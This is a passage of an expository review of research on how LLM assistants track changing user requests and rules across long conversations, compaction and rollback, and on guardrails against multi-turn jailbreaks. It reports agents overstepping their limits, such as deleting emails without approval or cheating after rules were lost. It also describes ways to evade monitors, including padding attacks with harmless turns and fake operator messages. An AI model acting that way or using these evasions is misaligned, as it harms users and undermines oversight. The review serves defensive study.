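In all the conversations so far, everything the user said remained true, but real users also revise and withdraw statements. The customer in the bank example might have set a limit of £500 and then lowered it to £200. An assistant that has stored both figures still has to determine which one applies.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who revealed details gradually, revised them, and moved on to related tasks. When each of these happened twice, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school arithmetic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 82%. These two models lost less on software repairs, where GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80% and Gemini from 86% to 84%. But three of the nine models tested, including GPT 5.1, fell to zero on the repairs, and GPT 5.1 often reached its limit on tool calls before it finished.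 Changing the task lowered scores more than changing a detail. GPT 5.5's arithmetic score fell 2 points after two revised details alone, compared with 11.5 points after two changes of task.

Tack and colleagues tested whether models had lost track of what users wanted by asking GPT 5.1 to state it at the end of each turn. It was right 98% of the time after one revised detail, but only 82% after two changes of task. They also gave GPT 5.5 a correct restatement of the request at every turn of a set of database tasks. In conversations where the task changed, the restatements raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. They therefore recovered 10 of the 15 missing points, but the model still lost the other 5 despite having an accurate record of the request.

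A change that the user considers and rejects can also cause errors. In an example from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user who wants the price of four bags suggests two instead, then decides to stay with four. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on a benchmark of 414 tasks.

| How the user presents the task | Average accuracy |
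|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| In one message, with a change proposed and rejected | 84.2% |
| Over several turns | 55.4% |
| Over several turns, with harmless clarifications | 51.0% |
| Over several turns, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Over several turns, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

The new errors often contained the value the user had rejected or replaced. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat things the user has mentioned as though they were in effect. In the same way, a bank customer who mentioned raising the limit to £500 and then decided against it could make an unapproved £450 payment more likely. The researchers also trained four smaller models to answer from the whole conversation as they would from the final version of the task alone. This raised the models' average accuracy by 10.8 points.

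Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux that treats these changes as edits to a written state. The state is a set of goals *G*, and each edit does one of three things:

- Add(*g*): *G* becomes *G* ∪ {*g*}
- Delete(*g*): *G* becomes *G* \ {*g*}
- Replace(*g*, *g*′): *G* becomes (*G* \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g*′}

Setting a payment limit is an addition, lowering it from £500 to £200 is a replacement, and cancelling it is a deletion. The conversations contain two kinds of outdated information. A "variant" is a value the user later replaces, and a "decoy" is a plausible requirement the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would lower the mark given by the task's original scoring program. At the end, the simulated user asks for the final answer without repeating what they still want.

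All eight models tested did worse in these conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of the 125 test tasks when it received the final version directly, but 18.4% after the conversations with the most changes. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%.

Conversations with more changes are also longer, so the researchers ran a control with the same number of turns. The user gave the final requirements in the first turn and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, scored .734 in this control, close to its .778 for a single message and far above the .469 it scored when the user made changes. Length alone explains little of the loss. However, the control also put all the requirements in one place, so the difference of .265 includes the effect of scattered information as well as outdated information. On the arithmetic tasks, the model scored .667 in both the control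 and the changing conversations.

### StateForge and the limits of a correct record

Zhang and colleagues then built StateForge, a harness that keeps a written record of what the user currently wants. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. After each user turn, a tracker model identifies any additions, deletions and replacements and applies them to the record.
2. If an item goes, so do the conclusions that depended on it. The record marks which items the user stated and which a model worked out from them.
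3. The harness places the updated record between the conversation history and the user's latest message. The history before it stays unchanged, so the system can reuse its KV cache.
4. The main model reads the history, the record and the latest message, and writes its answer.
5. A separate tracker keeps any requirements about the form of the answer. A final check compares the answer with them and can make the model try again.

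Step 2 would matter to the bank if the assistant had concluded from a £500 limit that the invoice needed no confirmation, and the customer then lowered the limit to £200. An ordinary summary might update the limit but keep "invoice: no confirmation needed". StateForge should remove both the old limit and the conclusion based on it.

The table gives average scores on the 125 test tasks, with Qwen3.5-122B as the main model. The .367 and the .469 above evidently come from different sets of runs, so the two comparisons are best read separately.

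| What the main model receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation, with a rolling summary | .354 |
| The conversation | .367 |
| The conversation, with compaction | .392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's record | .467 |
| The conversation and the correct final state | .549 |
| The final task in a single message | .778 |

StateForge's gain of .100 over the plain conversation is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval .030 to .171), but it may not come from the structure of the record. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two simpler methods that recapped the conversation using the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text. StateForge scored .428 and the recaps scored .441 and .403, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having a model stop and work out what still holds, whatever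 format it writes the result in.

The tracker's mistakes account for the difference of .082 between StateForge's record and the correct state. A better tracker could remove this difference, and it doesn't have to be as large as the main model. A tracker with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, although an untrained tracker with 2 billion did much worse.

The remaining .229, more than half of the total loss, persists even when the record is right. Giving the model a single message is close to giving it the correct state without the old conversation, so this figure is roughly the loss from leaving that conversation in view. This suggests that the bank might do better to replace the history with the record, as the mediator does. But the record in this comparison was perfect, and if a real tracker had dropped the £200 limit, a model without the history could not recover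 it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to resolve the changes itself, using examples in which a stronger system explicitly updated the state in its reasoning. The model's score rose from .296 to .461, while its score on single messages fell slightly, from .745 to .718. This supports the case for leaving state in the transcript, since a smaller model came close to StateForge's .467 without a separate tracker. But the model writes the state in its own reasoning, which a harness may discard before the next turn, leaving the bank with no lasting record to check.

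Asking the user to restate the full request may be the simplest remedy. In a simulated environment where the model could place orders and make bookings, the average score fell from .697 to .594 when the simulated user changed their mind. When the simulated user restated the full request before the end, the score was .720. A confirmation screen that lists everything the assistant is about to do might therefore help the model as well as the user, if the user's reply includes the details and not just "yes".

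### Models that repeat a rule and break it

A model can also break a rule that nobody has changed. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, describe a user who told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50. Eight turns later, it recommended $349 headphones.

The benchmark StateTrack-Bench tests whether a model that breaks a user's rule has forgotten it. The user sets a lasting rule, the conversation continues on related subjects without repeating the rule, and a later request tests whether the model still follows it. When the model fails, the researchers ask it which rules are in force, using a copy of the same conversation so that the question can't remind the model of the rule before the test.

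Seven models each took 125 tests, at depths of 3 to 12 turns. Success ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and the other five models scored between 90.4% and 98.4%. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could restate the rule it had failed to apply. This suggests that reminding a model of a rule's wording addresses only part of the problem.

These numbers are small, and Gemini accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In 27 of the other 32 (84.4%), the model knew the rule but still failed, which is only 3.6% of the 750 tests run on models other than Gemini. Passing also required a satisfactory answer to the immediate request, so some failures may not have involved breaking the rule. In a follow-up with ten tests per model, Gemini never restated the rule correctly, which casts some doubt on whether it knew the rule when it failed.

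Some rules are also hard to follow however well a model remembers them. At 50 turns, the other six models' five failures on numerical rules all involved counting something in the model's own answer, such as words. Comparing £450 with £200 is much easier, so these failures are a poor guide to how often an assistant would break a payment limit.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found the same pattern when seven models developed research proposals from a brief while the user kept pressing for improvements. Most of the models broke a firm requirement in more than half of these runs, even though they could restate it correctly. The rates depend heavily on which model judges the proposals, but human raters found more violations than the automated judge did. Having the model restate the brief at intervals helped some models but not others.

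Zhu and Yuan had more success with a structured reminder. Their method repeats the active rule at every turn, rewrites it as a condition that software can check, and checks each answer, allowing up to two retries. At 12 turns, it raised Gemini's score from 54.0% to 78.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88% to 96%, and GPT-5.4's from 96% to 99.2%. Repeating the rule produced 62% of the average improvement, rewriting it 14%, and checking the answers 24%.

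The researchers also tested what happens when the reminder is out of date, using 35 conversations in which the user cancelled or changed a rule. Given only the conversation, the models wrongly followed the old rule once. They followed it in 26 cases (74%) when the researchers inserted a record that still contained it, and in none when the record was updated.

This is very close to the test of changing £200 to £500 in the bank's record and watching what the assistant does. It is good evidence that a written state can control a model's behaviour even when the transcript contradicts it. In this small test, a wrong record worsened behaviour far more than a correct one improved it. The correct record raised the rate of proper behaviour only from 94%, with the transcript alone, to 97%.

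### Reminders and constraints

In almost all of these experiments, the written state was a reminder, meaning extra text for the model to read. A reminder makes the right action more likely, but the model can still take the wrong one. A constraint is a state that ordinary code enforces by checking each proposed action against it and blocking any that it forbids.

If the bank used a reminder at turn 9, its harness would insert the current limits and exceptions just before "Pay the invoice, £450." A current model would very probably ask before paying. But if it failed as often as GPT-5.4 still did with the structured reminder, it would make one in 125 such payments without asking.

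With a constraint, the model could only propose the payment, and only the bank's code could access the payment service. The code would hold the £450 until the customer confirmed, even if the model had lost turn 1 or treated the line in the invoice as true. The check in the structured reminder acts as a constraint only if the software withholds an answer that still fails after the last attempt. The State-Action Controller also uses code to change what a model does, but only to correct its database queries.

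A constraint works only if the code receives correct facts. If the model fills in the purpose of the payment and labels the invoice "rent", the £900 exception applies and the money goes out. Similarly, if the model can record that the customer has confirmed, it can do so by mistake and remove the safeguard. The bank would do better to take the confirmation from a button that only the customer can press, and to match the payee against the customer's landlord. How well such permissions withstand deliberate attempts to get round them is a separate problem.

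Code also controls only the actions it covers. It can hold the £450 without stopping the assistant from telling the customer that the invoice has been paid. It also can't respond to a customer's half-withdrawn doubt about a company, because that takes interpretation. The bank therefore has reason to use both a reminder, so that the assistant understands why it should ask and explains this sensibly, and a constraint, so that the payment doesn't depend on the assistant doing so.

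Errors in the record are more serious when code enforces it. If the tracker wrongly stored the limit as £2,000, code that reads only the record could not detect the mistake. A model that read the record as a reminder would also have turn 1 in its context and might detect the conflict, although the experiment with outdated rules suggests that it often wouldn't.

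## What is lost when a long conversation is shortened or rolled back

A model can check a wrong entry in the record against the customer's own words only while those words are in its context. The sufficiency argument also requires the full history to be in context. In a long session, the harness eventually replaces most of that history with a summary. The assistant then works from an explicit record that a model wrote in a single pass and the customer never confirmed.

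### How compaction works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ α × *L*

where ℓ(*H*) is the length of the history in tokens, *L* is the size of the context window, and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α at .8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. The default for α is .9 in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a fixed default of 150,000 tokens instead.

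When a conversation reaches Anthropic's threshold, the process is as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes a summary of it.
2. The server stores the summary in a "compaction block".
3. The model continues its reply from the summary.
4. On later requests, the server drops every message before the block.

From then on, the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the summary and any newer messages. If the conversation grows long again, the next summary starts from the previous one, so a detail missing from the first stays lost unless someone repeats it.

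Anthropic's default compaction prompt tells the model to write down whatever would help it continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention limits or permissions. A developer can replace this prompt. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes ways to keep the latest turns word for word, but these wouldn't protect the bank's customer, who set the limit in turn 1.

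Suppose compaction happens between turns 6 and 9, and the summary reads, "Ask before payments over £200, but up to £900 is fine. The customer has shared an invoice." Both amounts are correct, but the summary omits "for today's rent". At turn 9, the assistant could reasonably treat £900 as the current limit and send the £450. Code that took its limit from this summary would also allow the payment. Someone who checked only that the £200 rule had survived would miss the problem. The customer would have been safer if the summary had left out the £900 exception from turn 4, because the assistant would then have had only the £200 rule to apply.

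### How often rules disappear

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw started deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. To reproduce this, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

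In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 were among the 75 where the summary omitted the instruction.

The researchers then measured such losses more widely. They call this kind of instruction a side constraint, which affects how a task may be done but not what the task is. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. On average, the summarising methods kept 17% of the constraints.

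Retention varied widely around this average. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of constraints, depending on the setting. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. Introducing the rule as "an important constraint" raised retention, but only from 24.4% to 38.3% for the best open summariser in that setting.

The chat histories were also quite artificial. Each joined about 128 separate conversations, which might explain why a summariser would miss one sentence from the first. But Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using the records of agents that had worked on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

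### What models do once a rule has gone

An assistant that has lost a rule may still behave well, either by luck or because it would have been careful anyway. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often seven models went on to break the rule. Each session began with a rule, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request for something the rule forbade. The models, each from a different developer, included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A program checked each model's final action, for example whether it had emailed someone outside the company.

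No model broke the rule while it was fully visible. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than when it had never received it (37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task seem normal while leaving out the reason not to do it.

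For five models, Chen had another model judge the summaries. These five never broke the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary omitted it. A further test on GLM gives better evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM never broke the rule with a long, unshortened history, broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted the rule, and never broke it when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

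How often the rule was broken also depended on which model wrote the summary, often more than on which model acted on it. The table shows how often models broke the rule when Chen paired different summary writers with different agents, running each pair 15 times.

| Writer of the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
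| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record therefore came largely from its own summaries. The agent also mattered, since Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summary. A bank that uses a cheaper model to write the summaries would need to test that model too.

After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but only by 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing someone's social security number. The customer's £200 limit is of the first kind, since nothing in a model's training would make it refuse an ordinary £450 invoice. When Chen put the rule in the system prompt, which the harness preserved, compaction caused no additional violations.

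Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% is a poor estimate for ordinary use. In a separate test, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word summaries. But a long session may be compacted several times, and violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

### Why task scores barely change

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents can often still do their work even though compaction removes so much. They gave four models long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation, and started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reached compaction, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one set of tasks when compaction came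 early.

The summaries preserved the rules for the same work much less well. The programming task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

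Salle and colleagues attribute the difference to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but it cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. The benchmark also gives credit for finishing the task even if the agent no longer knows how the user wanted it done.

A similar pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, where an AI judge checked 269 of the users' instructions against the next summary. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions overall: 6.2% of those about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

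That figure differs from the 17% from Wang and colleagues partly because the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the instructions in the coding sessions described features, which Wang and colleagues would treat as part of the task. The coding summaries kept about 64% of the instructions most like side constraints. The remaining gap probably has several causes. Wang and colleagues used mostly open models and placed each constraint once, at the start of a long and sometimes disjointed history, whereas an instruction in a real session usually concerns the work in progress.

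The rate of violations depends on two further quantities, the chance that the summary drops the rule and the chance that the model breaks a rule it no longer has:

*P*(violation) = *P*(dropped) × *P*(violation if dropped) + *P*(kept) × *P*(violation if kept)

In the inbox experiment this is .75 × .37 + .25 × .08, or about .30. In Chen's test with judged summaries it is .78 × .38 + .22 × 0, also about .30. The match is a coincidence, but the formula shows how a model can lose most of its rules and still break them in only a minority of sessions. Task scores can stay high despite these violations because they usually don't count them.

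It is less clear that lost rules cause bad behaviour in long programming tasks. Salle and colleagues saw cheating begin before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started. All three studies used models that are now behind the best available. Newer models may write better summaries, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest, but about half of its summaries still left out a rule.

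### Keeping rules out of the summary

One remedy is to store the user's constraints separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraint into a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. When a model was then given two answers, one of which respected the constraint, it chose that answer about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. Asking the summariser to look out for constraints worked less well, and in the chat setting it kept fewer than 40% of them.

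Chen's version, called constraint pinning, exempts the rule from compaction and reinserts its exact words each time. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The models didn't become overcautious either, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the context.

Pinned text is only a reminder, and the rest of the summary can contradict it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to the inbox agent immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Similarly, if the bank pinned only turn 1, the assistant would read "ask above £200" beside a summary in which £900 was fine. The bank would also have to pin turn 4 in full, with its date, because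 "today's rent" would be unclear a week later without it.

Pinning also requires recognising which sentences are rules. Chen excludes constraints not stated in quotable form, so pinning wouldn't preserve the customer's remark, "Not sure I recognise this company." A model that reads user messages for constraints will also read the invoice pasted into turn 6, and might wrongly add its line about pre-approved payments to the list. Chen found that outside text could make a summariser more likely to omit a rule, and that a fake operator message could sometimes override a pinned rule. Such attacks threaten any stored record, not only summaries.

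### Compacted state that developers cannot read

The bank could catch a missing scope by reading the summary before the assistant acts on it, but only if the provider returns readable text, as Anthropic does. According to AWS's *Compaction*, the summary block in Anthropic's newer version also carries a signature, and the server rejects any block that someone has altered. The bank could see that "for today's rent" was missing but couldn't insert it. It would have to request another summary or state the full exception in a later message.

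With OpenAI's encrypted item, by contrast, the bank can't see whether anything is missing. The compacted conversation may also contain some earlier messages in readable form, but OpenAI doesn't specify which. According to an earlier version of its documentation, quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum, all user messages stayed word for word, while the assistant's messages, tool results and reasoning went into the encrypted item. That arrangement would keep both turns 1 and 4 and avoid most of the losses in the three studies, because those losses came from summaries that replaced users' messages.

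xAI's interface hides the most. xAI's *Context Compaction* describes one encrypted item that stands for the entire conversation, and tells developers that they can safely drop the original messages. The item preserves the system prompt, so a limit would be safer there than in a customer's message. A bank that followed the advice about dropping messages would have no readable copy of turn 1 unless it had kept one elsewhere.

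Providers return some of a model's reasoning in the same form. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of Gemini's thought process, which developers must send back with later requests to preserve the full context. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, another forum thread, quotes reference text saying that OpenAI has an option to return encrypted reasoning tokens for the same purpose. If the assistant had concluded at turn 6 that the invoice line carried no authority, the bank might be storing and resending that conclusion without being able to read it.

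Anthropic doesn't encrypt its summaries, so encryption isn't technically necessary. The Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction* page describes an optional field for an unencrypted summary that a program can show to the user. A customer who saw "up to £900 is fine" on the screen could object, but the display would help only if it matched what the model received.

Until providers offer something similar, the bank can test an unreadable item only by watching how the assistant behaves. It could copy the session, order a £450 payment in a simulation, and see whether the assistant asks first. Keeping the original messages and pinning the limits in readable text after the encrypted item would be simpler. UK AISI's Inspect already does part of this. When it compacts a conversation, it shortens what the model receives but keeps the full history.

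### Rolling a conversation back

Users sometimes want to remove information from a conversation. Suppose a customer realises at turn 7 that the invoice in turn 6 is fraudulent and deletes that turn. The application then removes it from the transcript. This works with a KV cache like vLLM's, which checks the text of each request. But some applications keep the cache and send only each new message, so the model continues from calculations that still include the invoice, even after it has been deleted from the transcript.

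*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether such leftovers change what a model does. An agent had to send a sensitive document, and its instructions authorised only the finance desk to receive it. During an exploratory step, the agent came across text naming a different recipient. The application then rejected that step, deleted it from the transcript and asked the agent to finish.

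To isolate the cache's effect, the researchers gave the model the same new text after the application had either kept the old cache or rebuilt it from the cleaned transcript. They tested 63 cases, combining seven open models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, three sources for the misleading text and three degrees of forcefulness.

The agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The outcome with the old cache always matched the outcome when the deleted text was still visible in the context, so deleting the text without rebuilding the cache made no difference. Even when the text only mentioned a recipient and gave no order, the agent sent the document there in 7 of the 21 cases.

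Two small models failed in all nine of their cases and three models failed in none, but failure had no clear relation to model size. When Zhang and Yang overwrote the false recipient in the cached text with the same number of neutral tokens, all 25 failures disappeared. The content of the deleted text had therefore caused the failures, not the extra length of the cache.

LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, can return a session to an earlier saved point, but using this rollback feature didn't help. The researchers confirmed that LangGraph had removed the rejected step from its records, yet the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. The rollback had worked as documented, restoring the transcript but not the model's cache. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures only from 25 to 14, presumably because nothing in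 the cache marked the content as rejected.

Three fixes worked in every case the researchers tried:

- rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript
- cutting the cache back to the last accepted turn
- restoring a copy saved before the rejected step

Shortening or rolling back a conversation affects only that session. Zhang and Yang estimate that, on a server shared by 64 customers, rebuilding one session's cache would take about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear and rebuild everyone's.

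The problem affects only applications that keep a session's cache and continue from it without checking it against the text. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers manage their caches, so a bank that rents a model would have to ask its provider. A bank that runs its own model can build the repair into its rollback code.

That code must also restore the written record. If the customer deletes turn 4, the code must remove the £900 exception from the record, the list of pinned rules and any summary written since. Otherwise, the assistant may keep using a permission that no longer appears in the conversation.

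## Detecting manipulation and risk that build up over many turns

A dishonest user can do harm even when the transcript is complete, by spreading a request over several turns that look ordinary. Someone who has got into a customer's account might ask the bank's assistant to accept a new payee, then to change the phone number on file, and then to make an exception to the payment limit. These requests are routine for a bank, so a guardrail that screens one message at a time is unlikely to stop any of them.

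Most research on this problem concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The problem also arises when a user's distress becomes clear only gradually.

### Why scores for single messages miss gradual attacks

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the failure precisely. Let *g* be a risk score based on one turn alone, with an alarm threshold τ, and let *G* be a score that also uses the earlier turns, with a threshold θ. A session shows "conversational risk accumulation" if it violates a policy and

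max *g*(turn) < τ, but max *G*(turn, given earlier turns) ≥ θ

The user may have split a prohibited request into questions that are individually harmless, pressed the model until it stopped refusing, or collected minor facts that together identify a person.

Suppose a guardrail scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks at .7, and ordinary messages score about .2. A gradual attack might produce the scores below. The last column is a running total of how far the scores exceed .2. This is a simple version of CUSUM, a method for detecting small but lasting changes in a series of measurements.

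| Turn | Score | Average so far | Running total above .2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .4 | .40 | .2 |
| 2 | .3 | .35 | .3 |
| 3 | .5 | .40 | .6 |
| 4 | .4 | .40 | .8 |
| 5 | .5 | .42 | 1.1 |

No message reaches .7, so the average can't either, but the running total passes .7 at turn 4. A running total can also cause false alarms. If a nurse asks about drug doses and every message scores .25, the total reaches .7 at turn 14.

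Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, built a detector along these lines for the software that passes messages between an application and a model. It searches for suspicious phrases, such as a claim that an administrator has given permission, and calculates

score = highest turn score + .45 × share of turns with a match + bonuses

The formula gives bonuses for several kinds of suspicious phrase, steadily rising scores, and repeated attempts at the same request. Four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5, but the formula gives them a combined score of 0.95. In a test on 10,654 conversations, it detected 90.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations.

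However, Corll built almost all of those attacks from sentences in a collection of known attack prompts. The detector found none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attacks used innocuous language. Adding up scores doesn't help if every turn scores zero. The formula also uses the share of suspicious turns rather than their number, so an attacker can lower the score by adding harmless messages.

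Accumulating scores across turns also adds little when single messages are enough to identify the attacker. *HRGuard* (2026), which describes a system for detecting relationship manipulation, found almost no difference between a cumulative score and a per-turn score, because the attackers' individual messages were already well above the threshold. Carrying information forward from earlier turns is most useful when the turns are suspicious only in relation to one another.

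### Carrying a learned state forward

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, carry forward a list of numbers whose meaning a neural network learns from examples. They work for Highflame, a company that sells AI security tools. Their detector works as follows:

1. A small language model converts the user's latest message into a list of numbers, *e*ₜ.
2. A recurrent neural network, which passes a state from each step to the next, combines *e*ₜ with the previous state *h*ₜ₋₁ to produce a new state *h*ₜ.
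3. A classifier uses both *h*ₜ and *e*ₜ to estimate the probability of an attack.

In the second step, the network calculates a candidate state *c*ₜ and moves part of the way towards it:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ × *c*ₜ

The network learns to set *z*ₜ, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. If a harmless message produces values near 0, the evidence from earlier turns stays almost unchanged. In principle, this makes it harder for an attacker to hide an attack by adding harmless messages.

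In a test with 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext had an F1 score of .84. The next best guardrails, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.3, each scored .67. DeepContext detected 83% of the attacks and Granite detected 57%. Their precision figures imply that both wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of harmless conversations, so DeepContext didn't detect more attacks than Granite just by flagging conversations more readily.

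Albrethsen and colleagues call the competing guardrails stateless, but Granite's .67 came from a version that read the last five turns. The test may favour DeepContext in other ways. The attacks had a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations a median of 4, and the two sets came from mostly different collections. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising length or style. Mishra and colleagues found that length alone perfectly separated the two classes in CoSafe, another collection of attacks. DeepContext's training data also included other conversations from some of the test collections. The result is promising, but an independent test with conversations of equal length would be much more convincing.

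DeepContext's state is separate from the assistant, but nobody can read it. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that regulated companies could monitor this state instead of reviewing large text logs. If the detector stopped a customer's payment, though, the bank's staff couldn't tell from the state's 2,048 numbers which request had caused the alarm.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, also learn a state, but they use an idea from control theory, the study of how to keep machines within safe limits. A barrier function defines a set of safe states, and a controller that respects it never lets the machine leave that set. For a conversation, one network updates the state from the user's message *u*:

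*x*ₖ = *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ)

A second network learns from safety ratings that GPT-4o gave to earlier answers. It estimates how the next answer would be rated, and calculates

*h*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ) = *P*(unsafe) − *P*(most likely safe rating)

The system blocks the message if *h* + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. The barrier function takes the highest value of *h* over all messages the user could plausibly send next, so a state counts as safe only if none of those messages would lead to a harmful answer.

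The filter's mathematical guarantee holds only if the networks model the conversation correctly and the set of possible messages covers what an attacker would send. In the experiments, the filter reduced the success rate of one attack method on GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5%, and the rates of two others from 56.5% to 26.0% and from 72.5% to 32.5%.

The filter also blocked harmless requests. GPT-4o's refusal rate on safe questions that sound dangerous rose from 0.4% to 2.6%. With the small open model Llama 3 8B, the same margin cut the score on a general knowledge exam from 66.0% to 46.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the filter blocking unfamiliar questions that arrived without context. A margin of zero kept the score at 64.5% but let 36% of attacks by one method succeed. All of the models are from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

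### Judging an answer before it is sent

The timing of a monitor's intervention also matters, because blocking too early turns away people with legitimate questions, and blocking too late means the attacker already has the last piece of information.

TurnGate addresses this by checking the model's proposed answer along with the conversation history. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes TurnGate as blocking at the earliest turn that would enable harm. TurnGate's training data include harmless conversations that look suspicious, which should make it less likely to block a conversation for its subject alone. The system in *THRD* (2026) instead evaluates an answer after sending it and uses the result at the next turn. That delay may be acceptable when an answer reveals only part of a dangerous method, but a check made after a bank transfer would be too late to prevent it.

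*Cognitive Firewall* criticises both systems for reading the whole conversation and then reducing it to a single score. A bank employee deciding whether to release a payment would want to know the reason for the alarm.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained a small moderator called STREAM to write out its reasoning. People labelled every turn of 2,177 conversations for malicious intent, with a category and a severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then explained each label, and the moderator learned from the labels and explanations. When STREAM detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the main model decides whether to answer. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar defence, which extracts cues from the conversation and scores two hypotheses before choosing an action.

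STREAM reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%. It did well against two methods (88% to 18% and 62% to 14%) but poorly against X-Teaming, which adapts its strategy during the conversation (100% to 90%). The main results don't include a false-alarm rate, but GPT-4.1's score on the general knowledge exam fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, which suggests that some warnings appeared on harmless questions.

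STREAM's explanations are readable but may not be reliable evidence of why it raised an alarm. Claude wrote the training explanations to fit labels that people had already chosen. Those people also knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they could recognise an innocent-looking first question as part of an attack. A moderator in a live conversation doesn't know that goal.

### A readable state with rules

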